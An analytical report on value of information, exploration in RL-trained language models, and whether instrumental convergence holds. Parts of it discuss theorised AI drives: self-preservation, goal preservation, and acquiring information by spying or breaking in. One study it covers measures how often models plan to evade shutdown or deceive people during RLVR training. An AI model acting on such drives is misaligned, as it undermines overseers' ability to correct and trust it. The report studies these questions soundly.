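The sum runs over the possible results of the observation. Looking first can't lower the expected payoff, because the agent could ignore the result and act as it would have anyway. If some result would make a different act better, looking first raises the expected payoff.

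Even an unreliable source can be worth listening to. Suppose a $1 bet on a horse wins or loses $1 with equal probability, so its expected profit is zero. A tipster predicts a win in half of the races, and the horse wins 70% of those races and 30% of the others. Someone who bets only when the tipster predicts a win expects to make 20 cents per race. The tip can still mislead in any single race, since the theorem is about averages.

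Frank Ramsey reached this result before Good did, in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson published an early version of the argument in 1931 (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

The theorem has several conditions:

- Looking costs nothing, including time and missed opportunities.
- Looking does not change the facts that determine which act succeeds.
- The agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and then chooses the act with the highest expected payoff.
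- The agent can tell exactly what it has learned.

Ahmed and Salow question the last condition with an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions. A glance narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring ones. One bet pays $1 if the position is an odd number and another pays $1 if it is even, and each costs 60 cents. Without looking, neither bet is worth buying. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the agent buys the "even" bet and loses. The same thing happens wherever the hand points, so the agent does better not to look. (If it knew exactly which three positions the glance had left, it could work out that the hand was at the middle one.)

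*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also doesn't hold for agents whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities. For the agents discussed here, though, the conditions on the cost and use of evidence matter more.

### When trying an unknown option pays

Agents often have to pay for information by trying something that may not work. Suppose a known option pays 0.5 per turn. An unknown option pays 1 every turn with probability 0.3 and otherwise pays nothing, ever, so one try is enough to find out which. An agent with T turns that tries the unknown option first can expect

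0.3 × T + 0.7 × 0.5 × (T − 1) = 0.65T − 0.35

The first term covers the case where the unknown option works and the agent stays with it. If the option fails, the agent wastes one turn and goes back to the known option. An agent that never tries the unknown option earns 0.5T.

| Turns | Known option throughout | Unknown option first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
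| 10 | 5.00 | 6.15 |

Trying the unknown option raises expected reward only when at least three turns remain. If the agent could learn the option's value without using a turn, its expected reward over T remaining turns would be 0.65T. This exceeds the known option's 0.5T even with one turn left, as Good's theorem implies. Having to try the option lowers the expected reward by 0.35, because 70% of the time the agent loses a turn worth 0.5.

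More generally, if the unknown option works with probability p, trying it first increases expected reward when p is greater than 1/(T + 1). The option must be more likely than not to work if there is only one turn, but a 10% chance is enough if there are ten.

### Why a single answer gives no reason to explore

In ordinary RLVR, the policy answers a question once and keeps no memory of its other rollouts. It is in the position of an agent with one turn. Suppose the two options are methods for solving a type of problem. The familiar method solves half the problems, the new one solves 30%, and the model can't tell in advance which problems suit which method. If the model uses the new method with probability q, its expected reward is

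0.5 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q = 0.5 − 0.2q

The expected reward is highest when q is zero. As before, the policy receives no reward for information that the new method provides to other rollouts or to later training.

(Training can still reinforce the new method on problems where a rollout happens to succeed with it, and backtracking within a long answer can still pay.)

### Learning to explore from reward alone

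If a policy has several turns and a memory, training can reward it for learning well within a task. Meta-reinforcement learning does this by training an agent on many related tasks, with repeated tries at each. The agent's weights stay fixed during a task, but its memory of earlier tries can change what it does next.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether a language model would explore when trained on task reward alone. They fine-tuned a pretrained Llama 3.2 3B to choose among three slot machines, each with its own fixed payout rate. After each episode, the task had a 1/n chance of ending, in which case the machines got new rates, so a task lasted n episodes on average. The model could read only a limited number of recent tokens, which recorded its actions and their results.

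They compared the model with two standard methods, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible payout rates for each machine, draws one rate from each range and plays the machine with the highest draw. In the table, 0 is the average score of random play and 1 is the score of an agent that always plays the best machine.

| Average episodes per task | Memory (tokens) | ε-greedy | Thompson sampling | Llama |
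|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,024 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 1,024 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 |
| 30 | 256 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.792 |
| 30 | 64 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.547 |
| 30 | 32 | 0.499 | 0.614 | −0.052 |

Llama beat both methods when tasks were long and it had enough memory. Beating Thompson sampling is less impressive than it sounds, because that method aims for good long-run results and can explore too much in a short task. Llama's score was close to zero when tasks did not recur or when its memory was very short.

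Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration needs both recurring tasks and memory. Reasoning about the value of information supports this, but the scores are weak evidence for it because they measure reward, not exploration. When every episode uses new machines, no strategy can beat random play on average, so the model was certain to score near zero whether or not it explored. A model that forgets its results will also score badly, however carefully it samples the machines. Amayuelas and colleagues see a similar problem in agent benchmarks, most of which score the final outcome and not whether the agent's predictions improved.

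The gradual decline with shorter tasks would be expected if information is worth less when there are fewer later episodes to use it in. Training discounted each later episode by a factor of 0.9. With the chance of the task ending included, the next episode counted for about 87% as much as the current one when tasks lasted 30 episodes on average, and 60% when they lasted three. In the example with the unknown option, if turns continue indefinitely and each counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, trying that option first is the better choice when the fraction is above 57%.

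### Exploring without credit for later rewards

Rentschler and Roberts also trained a model that gave no weight to rewards after the current episode. It did about as well on the slot machines, even though this change should have removed any reason to explore for later benefit. Its choices were close to random at first and became more predictable as it gathered experience.

They suggest that the model accidentally did something like Thompson sampling. Its estimates of the payout rates may have varied with small details of the text in its memory, especially when it had little evidence, so it would sometimes have rated a less familiar machine highest and played it. They describe this mechanism as unproven.

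Greedy choice might also explain some of the result. If payout rates are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an untried machine pays 0.5 on average. After one loss, the estimate for a machine falls to one third, so an agent that maximizes only the next reward will switch to an untried machine and so learn about it. This works because all the machines initially look equally good. In the example above, the unknown option looks worse than the known one from the start, so a greedy agent would never try it.

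Under either explanation, the model was not seeking information as this report defines it, because its training did not reward actions for their benefit to later episodes.

Credit for later rewards mattered more in Frozen Lake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid with holes to reach a goal. Arriving sooner earned a larger reward, and the layout stayed the same throughout a task. The model scored 0.670 with credit for later episodes and 0.408 without it. It also needed more memory than in the slot machine task, and its score fell to 0.120 with 256 tokens. It usually visited a wide range of squares early in a task and later kept to routes that led to the goal. But it sometimes walked repeatedly into walls, and in some trials it found a goal early by chance and stopped exploring.

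Rentschler and Roberts supplied some of the exploration themselves. They trained Llama only on data from agents that chose actions uniformly at random, so it never had to discover the rewards through its own choices. A model that learned only from its own greedy choices might stop trying a machine before learning its value. Rentschler and Roberts also filled the model's memory with records of random actions before each test. If any of these records came from the same task, the model started with information it had not needed to look for.

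The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn an exploration strategy from task reward when someone else provides varied data, but not that the model would have produced that data itself. It also had no untrained network for comparison, so it does not show how much Llama's pretraining helped. Rentschler and Roberts note that earlier work had trained recurrent networks to explore through reward alone.

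### Giving early attempts credit for later success

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with their method, LaMer, which allows up to three attempts at a task and gives earlier attempts part of the credit for later success. They compared the result with the same model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same number of attempts per update for both. The table shows the strongest ordinary method they tested, GiGPO, a relative of GRPO.

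| Task | Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third. Both tasks hide information from the agent. MineSweeper hides the mines, and Webshop, a simulated online shop, requires the agent to look through products. LaMer did not do worse on the first attempt at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which the whole board is visible. One would expect this pattern if the model gave up some immediate success to learn things it could use later.

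That sacrifice makes sense under LaMer's objective, which values success on the second attempt at 0.6 and success on the third at 0.36. On MineSweeper, LaMer's expected reward is

0.441 + 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.36 × 0.080 = 0.60

For GiGPO it is 0.54. (This counts every success as 1 and ignores discounting within an attempt.)

The ordinary model gained little from extra attempts because it kept failing the same tasks. If each attempt at MineSweeper had an independent 52% chance of success, three attempts would solve 89% of the boards, but GiGPO solved 55%. LaMer's attempts were more varied than GiGPO's, and the base model's were the most varied but rarely succeeded.

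These results do not show whether the agent seeks information or only uses what it comes across. Each new attempt starts from the same position, so an agent that hits a mine can avoid that square next time, even if it was not trying to learn anything. Success also depends on what the agent carries over between attempts. On MineSweeper, the success rate within three attempts was 69.5% when the model could read only a record of its earlier attempts, and 80.5% when it could read only its own written reflections on them. A more direct test would be to tell the trained model that it has just one attempt and check whether it plays more safely.

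The learned strategy carried over to some new tasks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Jiang and colleagues left two types of chore out of training. On tasks that involved cooling an object, LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On tasks that involved placing two objects, the figures were 50.2% and 36.0%. The main drawback was that training took about twice as long, because attempts have to run one after another.

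LaMer has no novelty bonus, but its designers still shaped its exploration by grouping attempts in threes, asking the model to reflect after each failure, and choosing a discount that sets how much later success counts. The best discount was 0.9 for MineSweeper and 0.6 for the other two tasks.

### Task reward and noise

Exploring to do better at a task has an advantage over exploring for surprise, because noise can be surprising but doesn't help with later choices. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* compares the two in small transformers trained for the purpose. In one experiment, a policy chose where to measure an unknown function, and the measurements were noisier in some squares of a fixed checkerboard pattern than in others.

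A policy that received a bonus for surprising measurements learned to favour the noisy squares, and its data was less useful than data from random choices. A policy trained on task reward chose more informative measurements and did about as well as policies trained on two versions of learning progress.

In Mastermind, where the player guesses a hidden code of coloured pegs, the surprise bonus worked nearly perfectly when the feedback was reliable, but did worse than random guessing when one colour in each game produced false feedback.

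The task reward in these experiments measured how well a model could predict the function or identify the code from the agent's observations, so the agent could earn it only by gathering information. The experiments show that such a reward can produce efficient exploration, but they provide little evidence about rewards for goals that depend less directly on gathering information. For example, an agent solving a self-contained mathematics problem has much less reason to look for more information.

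### Whether capable models explore enough

*Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on slot machine problems and found that they did not explore reliably without substantial help. Those models are now old, and more recent tests use realistic work, where the ideal amount of exploration is harder to determine.

Engländer and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They planted solutions that took almost no effort to obtain, yet the agents often ignored them. For gpt-oss-120b, the planted solutions raised the success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, from 40.5% to 43.1% on AppWorld, and from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software problems. The success rate would have risen far more if the agent had used the solution every time it appeared.

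To test whether agents were avoiding the solutions on purpose, Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agents' reasoning in runs where they saw the solution but didn't use it. It found no mention of the solution, which makes deliberate refusal less likely. Agents used the solution when the researchers put it in the user's prompt or in the agent's first reasoning step, so they could understand it, although an agent may also take a solution in the prompt as permission to use it.

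Good's theorem assumes that the agent will act on what it learns, and the example with the unknown option shows how much depends on this. Suppose that when the unknown option turns out to work, the agent switches to it only with probability u and otherwise returns to the known one. The expected gain from trying it first becomes

0.15 × u × (T − 1) − 0.2

An agent that always uses what it finds needs three turns for this to be positive. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solutions it found at a rate of 46% with high reasoning effort and 18% with low effort. An agent would need four turns at the first rate and nine at the second. At the rate of about 0.5% seen on AppWorld, it would need 268. Training on task reward may therefore fail to encourage exploration in an agent that rarely uses its discoveries, because exploring seldom leads to more reward.

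The agents' tools and instructions also mattered:

- Adding a file-editing tool raised success on SWE-Bench Verified but made agents less likely to use a solution they had seen. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with the editor fell back on familiar routines.
- Telling agents to explore before acting raised success on the original benchmarks, with no planted solutions, by 2.6% on average. This is better evidence of too little exploration than the ignored solutions are, because exploring more helped with the actual task.

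Training on a narrow set of tasks seems to make the problem worse. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Cohere's Command A Reasoning model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader set of command-line tasks, then tested both on AppWorld with planted solutions. The AppWorld copy solved more tasks in one attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but fewer within ten (65.8% against 69.0%). It used the planted solution at least once in ten attempts on 26.9% of tasks, compared with 41.5% for the other copy.

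They also tried three kinds of fine-tuning to make agents respond to unexpected information. One favoured runs with curious opening moves, another removed files and later restored them, and the third inserted misleading steps from which the agent had to recover. None helped, but all three were supervised, so they did not test whether a reward that depended on using discoveries would work, as it seems to have done in LaMer.

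The agents in this study ran on gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and Command A Reasoning, which are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Evidence on newer models is mixed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and reused existing ideas. These tasks require models to gather context and use tools (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), so the models could have gained from looking further.

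Poor judgement, as well as a weak tendency to explore, could lead a model to rely on its first attempt. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. An agent that overrates its first draft will see little reason to try alternatives, even if it otherwise values information correctly.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, show that a language model can explore very efficiently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%. It quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, as saying the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Random trial and error would use far more actions.

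Memory may have mattered here too. According to MindStudio, an AI software company, OpenAI got the score with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models in its comparison ran under less favourable conditions. OpenAI has not published the rewards it used in training, so the result does not show whether task reward alone taught the model to explore this well.

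## Whether training without bonuses counts against a convergent drive to explore

The idea that agents with very different goals would tend to seek information comes mainly from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued for it years before anyone trained language models to reason. Neither predicted that capable agents would value knowledge for its own sake, which affects whether training without curiosity bonuses can count as evidence against their argument.

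### What Omohundro and Bostrom claimed

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient or learns faster, it will play better from then on, so Omohundro expects it to try to improve itself. It would also want to understand its own design in detail first, because a careless change could alter its goals, so the knowledge it seeks in this argument is mostly about itself.

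*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) extends the argument to the outside world. There, Omohundro defines a drive as a tendency that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts it. The chess robot would want money for chess books and tutors, and systems in general would want to get information by trading, spying, breaking in or using better sensors. Omohundro also describes an "exploration drive", but this is a search for more resources, eventually in space. An agent that plays Atari games for a novelty bonus explores in quite another sense. (*The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), an earlier paper by Omohundro, lists creativity as one of four drives, alongside efficiency, self-preservation and acquiring resources.)

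The usual statement of the thesis comes from Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because achieving these would improve an agent's chances of reaching its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He covers information under cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning leads to better decisions, and for similar reasons "agents will tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information".

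Bostrom then limits the claim considerably:

- Information that will never affect a decision has no instrumental value.
- An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own.
- Knowledge takes time, effort and storage, so an agent may prefer to have less of it. (Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a rock, attaches itself for good and digests part of its own brain.)
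- An agent may do better by staying ignorant if others would respond to what it knows.

Bostrom also lists scientific curiosity among the values that nobody should assume a superintelligence will share. Even the word "drive" seems misleading to him, because filing a tax return helps people with many of their goals, but people would not normally call that a drive.

### Three claims about information

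Discussions of a "drive to explore" tend to run together three claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Content | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Having more information would help agents with most goals | Whether knowing more raises the best achievable payoff across many tasks |
| Disposition | Training for various goals tends to produce agents that seek information when it pays | Whether trained agents choose informative actions more often when they can use the results |
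| Intrinsic value | Such agents come to value information for itself | Whether they pay for information they cannot use |

When information is free, Good's theorem supports the claim that exploration is useful. The claim that agents will tend to explore needs further support, because an agent may fail to recognise a useful observation, or its training may never have given it a reason to look. Bostrom's thesis combines a claim about usefulness with a prediction about what agents will pursue, and does not involve intrinsic value.

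None of this requires a view about whether machines have minds. Salib (2026) notes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that one can treat words such as "goal" and "belief" as metaphors, since an agent that can carry out complex plans will act as if it had goals and beliefs.

### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes that an agent will pursue something just because it would be useful. Gallow separates what would be valuable for an agent to have from what would be rational for it to pursue. For example, being a billionaire might help Gallow reach various goals, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure.

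To test the second, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly drawn desires. Each possible outcome gets a number for how well it would satisfy Sia, and the numbers are independent, with the same average. Gallow proves that for any two plans, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more options, however, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, that keep its desires unchanged (at least in many decisions), or that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no such bias towards cognitive enhancement, and suspects a slight bias against it, because Sia cannot foresee what it would choose once its thinking had improved.

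The bias against chance is modest. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance with

‖P‖ = √(Σ P(W)²)

where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world W. The result is 1 for an act with one certain outcome and 0.5 for an act with four equally likely outcomes. If Sia chooses between two acts of the first kind and one of the second, and its desires follow a normal distribution, it picks the uncertain act about 28% of the time and each of the others about 36% of the time.

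A commenter on an earlier version of the paper, *Instrumental Convergence? [Draft]*, objected to comparing two complete plans, because most of the best plans could begin with the same useful step even if any two are evenly matched. One of Gallow's own examples shows how. Every day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are five prizes, each equally likely to be Sia's favourite, Sia will wait on the first day unless it likes the first prize best, so it waits that day 80% of the time.

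Gallow replied that two biases work against each other when the early step is something like improving technology. More plans begin with that step, but those plans also leave more to chance, and Gallow had no idea which effect would be stronger.

Gallow's assumptions can be applied to a simple case in which two closed boxes hold different prizes and Sia may look inside before choosing one. If Sia cares only about the prize, looking is better whichever prize it prefers. But Gallow also allows for desires about looking itself, so Sia values four possible worlds, one for each prize with looking and one for each prize without. Looking gives Sia the better of two worlds, and not looking gives it an even gamble between the other two. If these values are normally distributed, Sia prefers to look about 70% of the time. If looking also lowers the value of a world by one standard deviation, the figure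 falls to about 34%.

So random desires can favour seeking information, even though the result about pairs of plans might suggest otherwise. But Gallow is right that usefulness alone does not determine what an agent will do, since a moderate penalty for seeking information reverses the tendency here.

Sia may even give something up to avoid information. In an example Gallow uses to compare theories of rational choice, Sia wants only paperclips. A perfect predictor gave Sia 100 of them in advance if it foresaw that Sia would later hand one back. If Sia first learns the prediction, handing one back can only lose a paperclip, so Sia will refuse. The predictor will have foreseen this and given Sia nothing. On one standard theory, Sia will therefore give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, then hand one back and end up with 9. (If Sia could bind itself to a plan, it would keep the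 90 and end up with 99.) Bostrom allows for such cases by noting that the usual proof of the value of information assumes other agents cannot see into the agent's workings.

Other commenters objected to the random draw. One argued that similar worlds should get similar values, which Gallow's independence assumption rules out. Another argued that "most goals" has no clear meaning except as the goals that actual training tends to produce. Gallow answered that a random draw was the most natural reading of Bostrom. If the second commenter is right, only evidence about trained agents can settle the thesis. Gallow similarly calls for more empirical work on what desires future AI systems are likely to have.

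*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends convergence. Tarsney counts information and cognitive enhancement as ways of increasing power, and describes Gallow and David Thorstad, who makes a similar case, as mainly finding that the thesis lacks support. Tarsney proves that power, suitably defined, is a convergent goal, but also that no such definition can rank every pair of options.

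The same limit applies to information. A free map of rivers and roads is at least as useful to any traveller as a map of the rivers alone, but whether a map of the rivers is more useful than a map of the roads depends on where the traveller is going. The thesis may therefore predict that an agent will gather information before it acts, but not which information it will gather.

Some critics dispute other parts of the thesis. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. That claim, if true, would not affect the case for seeking information.

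### The argument from designers' practice

The history of curiosity bonuses seems to offer some of the evidence that Gallow asks for. The argument has three premises:

1. Designers repeatedly gave their agents a form of curiosity.
2. They did so because it helped across many different tasks.
3. When designers keep making the same addition for different tasks, this is evidence that the addition is useful for most goals.

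The history of the field supports the claim that designers repeatedly added curiosity. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) traces its framework of artificial curiosity back to 1990, and Schmidhuber (2010) describes agents built since then with an "intrinsic desire to build a better model of the world". Bonuses based on visit counts, prediction errors and random network distillation followed. But the designers read each other's papers and often tested on the same games, so their inventions were not independent. They also shared the example of human curiosity, and *Driven by Compression Progress* compares its ideas with Jean Piaget's account of how children learn. Their repeated use of curiosity is therefore weaker evidence for a convergent drive to explore than independent discoveries would be.

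The claim that curiosity helped across many tasks is doubtful. In Ali Taïga and colleagues' comparison, bonuses mostly failed to beat ε-greedy, even on hard Atari games. Researchers chose Montezuma's Revenge as a benchmark because ordinary agents failed at it, so success there shows that bonuses can solve a particular problem, but not how common that problem is.

Designers have repeatedly invented exploration bonuses, which shows that exploration is useful but not that agents tend to develop a drive to explore on their own. The argument for convergence resembles one in biology, where the separate evolution of eyes in many lineages suggests that sight is useful for many ways of life. The cases differ because natural selection produced the eyes, whereas designers wrote the bonuses.

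At best, the argument supports the usefulness claim. It may count slightly against the disposition claim, since designers would not have needed to add a bonus if task reward had already produced agents that looked for information. As for intrinsic value, an agent trained on a bonus may come to prefer novelty, but only because someone rewarded it for novelty.

### What a bonus shows about an agent

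An agent's need for a bonus showed more about how hard it was to train than about what it wanted. Training cannot reinforce behaviour that never leads to reward, whether that behaviour is seeking information or climbing ladders in Montezuma's Revenge. The failure of those agents without a bonus is therefore weak evidence against a convergent drive to explore, because their training gave such a drive almost no chance to develop, even if it would have been useful.

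When the bonus works, it provides a signal until the agent finds the task reward. The training procedure usually keeps the record of what is new, while the policy receives only observations from the game. By the end of training, the policy may follow a learned route with no tendency to investigate. Dai and colleagues' best schedule for language models, in which a strong bonus ended abruptly, also suggests that the bonus is a temporary aid to training.

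One could test whether a general drive to explore remains after training by freezing the policy, removing the bonus and checking whether the agent still explores an unfamiliar game when it has time to use what it finds. Success on the original game does not show that it would.

If earlier agents needed bonuses mainly because reward was hard to find, then training without bonuses mainly shows that reward has become easier to find. Supporters of the thesis can't dismiss the missing bonuses as a detail of training and still treat the earlier ones as evidence of what agents in general would pursue.

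### The objection from language models

Someone who doubts the thesis could argue that capable agents do not need curiosity, because training without curiosity bonuses produced strong reasoning models. They could then conclude that information-seeking is not convergent, because capable agents would need curiosity if it were. The table compares each step of this argument with the three claims.

| Step | Usefulness | Disposition | Intrinsic value |
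|---|---|---|---|
| Training succeeded without a bonus | Little effect if the model already had the relevant information | Little effect, because the reward does not show whether the model seeks information | Rules out one way of instilling it |
| Capable agents do not need curiosity | Plausible for problems that contain everything needed to solve them | Does not follow, because the model may have learned to investigate anyway | Some support for doubt |
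| A convergent drive would have made a bonus necessary | True only where reward is otherwise out of reach | Backwards, because an agent that learns to investigate from task reward needs no bonus | Irrelevant, because the thesis does not include it |

The last step is the weakest. Bostrom's thesis predicts that agents will seek information because it serves their goals, even when nobody rewards them for seeking it. Training without a bonus is therefore the right condition for testing the thesis, but the absence of a bonus is not itself evidence for or against it. That evidence has to come from observing what the trained agents do.

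The evidence from trained agents is mixed. The MineSweeper agents that got credit for later attempts seem to have given up some early success to learn more, while other agents ignored solutions that researchers had planted for them. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to recognise more reliably what serves their goals, so failures by weaker models are weaker evidence against a convergent drive. However, a supporter who excuses every failure this way should specify in advance how capable an agent must be before a failure counts.

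The objection does succeed against the argument from designers' practice. Some designers now build capable learning agents for hard problems without adding curiosity, so the thesis can no longer draw support from the claim, plausible for a while, that all of them end up adding it.

### Three places the exploring could have gone

The natural reply is that language models do depend on exploration, but most of it happened before reinforcement learning began. This is plausible, though it could mean several things.

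The model inherits, among other things, the recorded results of human inquiry. People spent centuries trying methods that failed, and textbooks preserve the ones that worked. A model that has read that the first n odd numbers add up to n² doesn't need to discover it. This is close to Bostrom's case of the agent with reliable expert advice. The record supports the usefulness claim, because people found these things worth finding out, but it also gives the model less reason to investigate for itself. A model can also hold these results, as a library does, without being an explorer itself.

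Text also contains exploratory habits. In forum posts, lecture transcripts and worked solutions, people check steps, abandon methods and try smaller cases. A model can learn to do the same, as Llama did from Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown examples. The habit is then a disposition of the agent, stored in its weights, and it can help with problems that nobody has written about.

Even so, a habit learned from text is limited evidence for convergence. The model may have picked it up by imitation, even if it served none of the model's goals. The writers were also all human, so their texts don't cover agents with very different goals. It would be better evidence if reinforcement learning strengthened the habit when it increases reward and weakened it when it doesn't. The Countdown experiments fit this pattern, since reinforcement learning strengthened some habits and weakened others, but they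 tested only one goal.

Developers do the rest of the exploration when they decide how many answers to sample, which problems to include and in what order, and which groups to discard. Cai and colleagues measured how many attempts each problem took before choosing what to train on. This is information-seeking in the full sense, but the researchers and their software did it, and the model had no part in the decision. The curriculum is also separate from the model, so a developer can use the model without it.

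Choices made during reinforcement learning are not part of the prior. The reply therefore explains how training could succeed without a bonus, but it gives the disposition claim some support only if exploring became a habit of the model.

### Whether the reply can be tested

The reply is circular if researchers infer the strength of a model's prior from whether the model needed a bonus, because it could then explain any result. To avoid this, they can measure the prior before reinforcement learning starts, by counting how often the base model solves the training problems over many attempts and how often it checks its work. They can then predict which runs will need a bonus.

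The reply should also be compared with an alternative explanation that could be true. One alternative is that most useful tasks never required much exploration by anyone, and that curiosity bonuses were needed only for a few unusual games. The table compares the predictions of this alternative with those of three versions of the reply. The third version adds that task reward itself produced a disposition to seek information.

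| Change | Recorded results did the work | Copied habits did the work | Task reward built a disposition | Little exploring was ever necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove checks and failed attempts from the training text, but keep finished solutions | Little loss on familiar problems | Large loss, especially on new problems | Loss at first, then recovery if the model sometimes succeeds | Little loss |
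| Lengthen the tasks and hide facts that no text contains | Large loss | Some loss | More looking early in the task | Little loss beyond the extra length |
| Charge the agent for each check | Little effect | Checks continue at much the same rate | Checks become rarer as the price rises | Few checks at any price |

The most direct test of whether copied habits matter would be to remove exploratory text from the pretraining data. Gandhi and colleagues ran a similar test when they compared mathematics text containing many of these habits with text containing few. But they added the text to a model that was already extensively pretrained, and they tested one small model on one game. Removing exploratory text from an entire pretraining collection would be far harder, because people also describe their false starts in novels, bug reports and code comments. If a model trained only on finished solutions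 did just as well on unfamiliar problems, copied habits could not be the explanation.

Longer tasks with hidden facts can test how much a model relies on recorded results. An agent that has to find out how one company's undocumented software behaves cannot have read the answer during pretraining. If training without a bonus works as well there as it does on textbook mathematics, recorded results matter less than the reply implies. If progress stalls until designers add a bonus or let early actions earn credit for later success, the reply becomes more plausible. Researchers would have to keep the tasks similarly difficult in other respects, since almost any explanation is consistent with longer tasks being harder.

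Researchers can distinguish a copied habit of checking from a disposition that serves the agent's goal by deducting points for each check. Suppose a check corrects the agent's answer 10% of the time and each correction adds 30 points. A check then adds 3 points on average, so the agent should check when the deduction is 2 points and skip the check when it is 4. It should also skip the check once its answer is final. An agent that has only learned that good solutions contain checks would check in every case. Researchers should also vary the deduction during training, because a model that has never lost points for checking may not have learned to respond to the deduction.

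A test of convergence also needs agents with different goals. RLVR usually rewards correct answers, so the reasoning models it produces have roughly the same goal. Researchers could put copies of a base model in the same partly hidden environment and reward one for profit, another for speed and a third for building something. If all of them learned to look around first, and did so less when looking was useless, that would be considerable evidence for the disposition claim.

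Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, 2026) tracked other supposedly convergent behaviours through training. They gave 76 scenarios to 16 saved versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think. Another model judged whether each response showed instrumental reasoning, such as plans to evade shutdown or deceive people.

| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental reasoning |
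|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Between fine-tuning and the final model, the behaviour disappeared in 13 scenarios and appeared in 3. The rate also fell in a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct mathematics or code give a model little direct reason to acquire resources or preserve itself.

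The exact rates are uncertain. A second judge agreed with the first on 69% of responses on average, and on only 55% near the peak. The researchers also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, which could remove the conclusions of a model that reasons at length. More importantly, none of the six categories covers information-seeking, and a written plan in an imagined scenario is not an action with consequences.

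Still, researchers could test the disposition claim with the same method by giving every saved version the Horizon Task. If RLVR builds a disposition to seek information, the extra preference for the less familiar machine in longer games should grow during training. A model that only becomes more or less random would not show that growth.

### When missing bonuses are evidence

Evidence counts against a claim if it is less likely when the claim is true than when it is false. In terms of odds,

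odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

The evidence is that developers successfully trained an agent without a curiosity bonus. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the reasoning, and each row starts with a 50% probability that the claim is true.

| Situation | Claim | Chance if true | Chance if false | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
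|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base model already gives some good answers | Usefulness or disposition | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| The prior is weak, and the agent cannot learn to explore from task reward | Usefulness | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 25% |
| The prior is weak, but the agent has memory, several turns and some early reward | Disposition | 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% |

When the base model already gives some good answers, training without a bonus is likely to succeed whether or not a drive to explore is convergent, so success is neutral evidence. This is the case for most competition mathematics.

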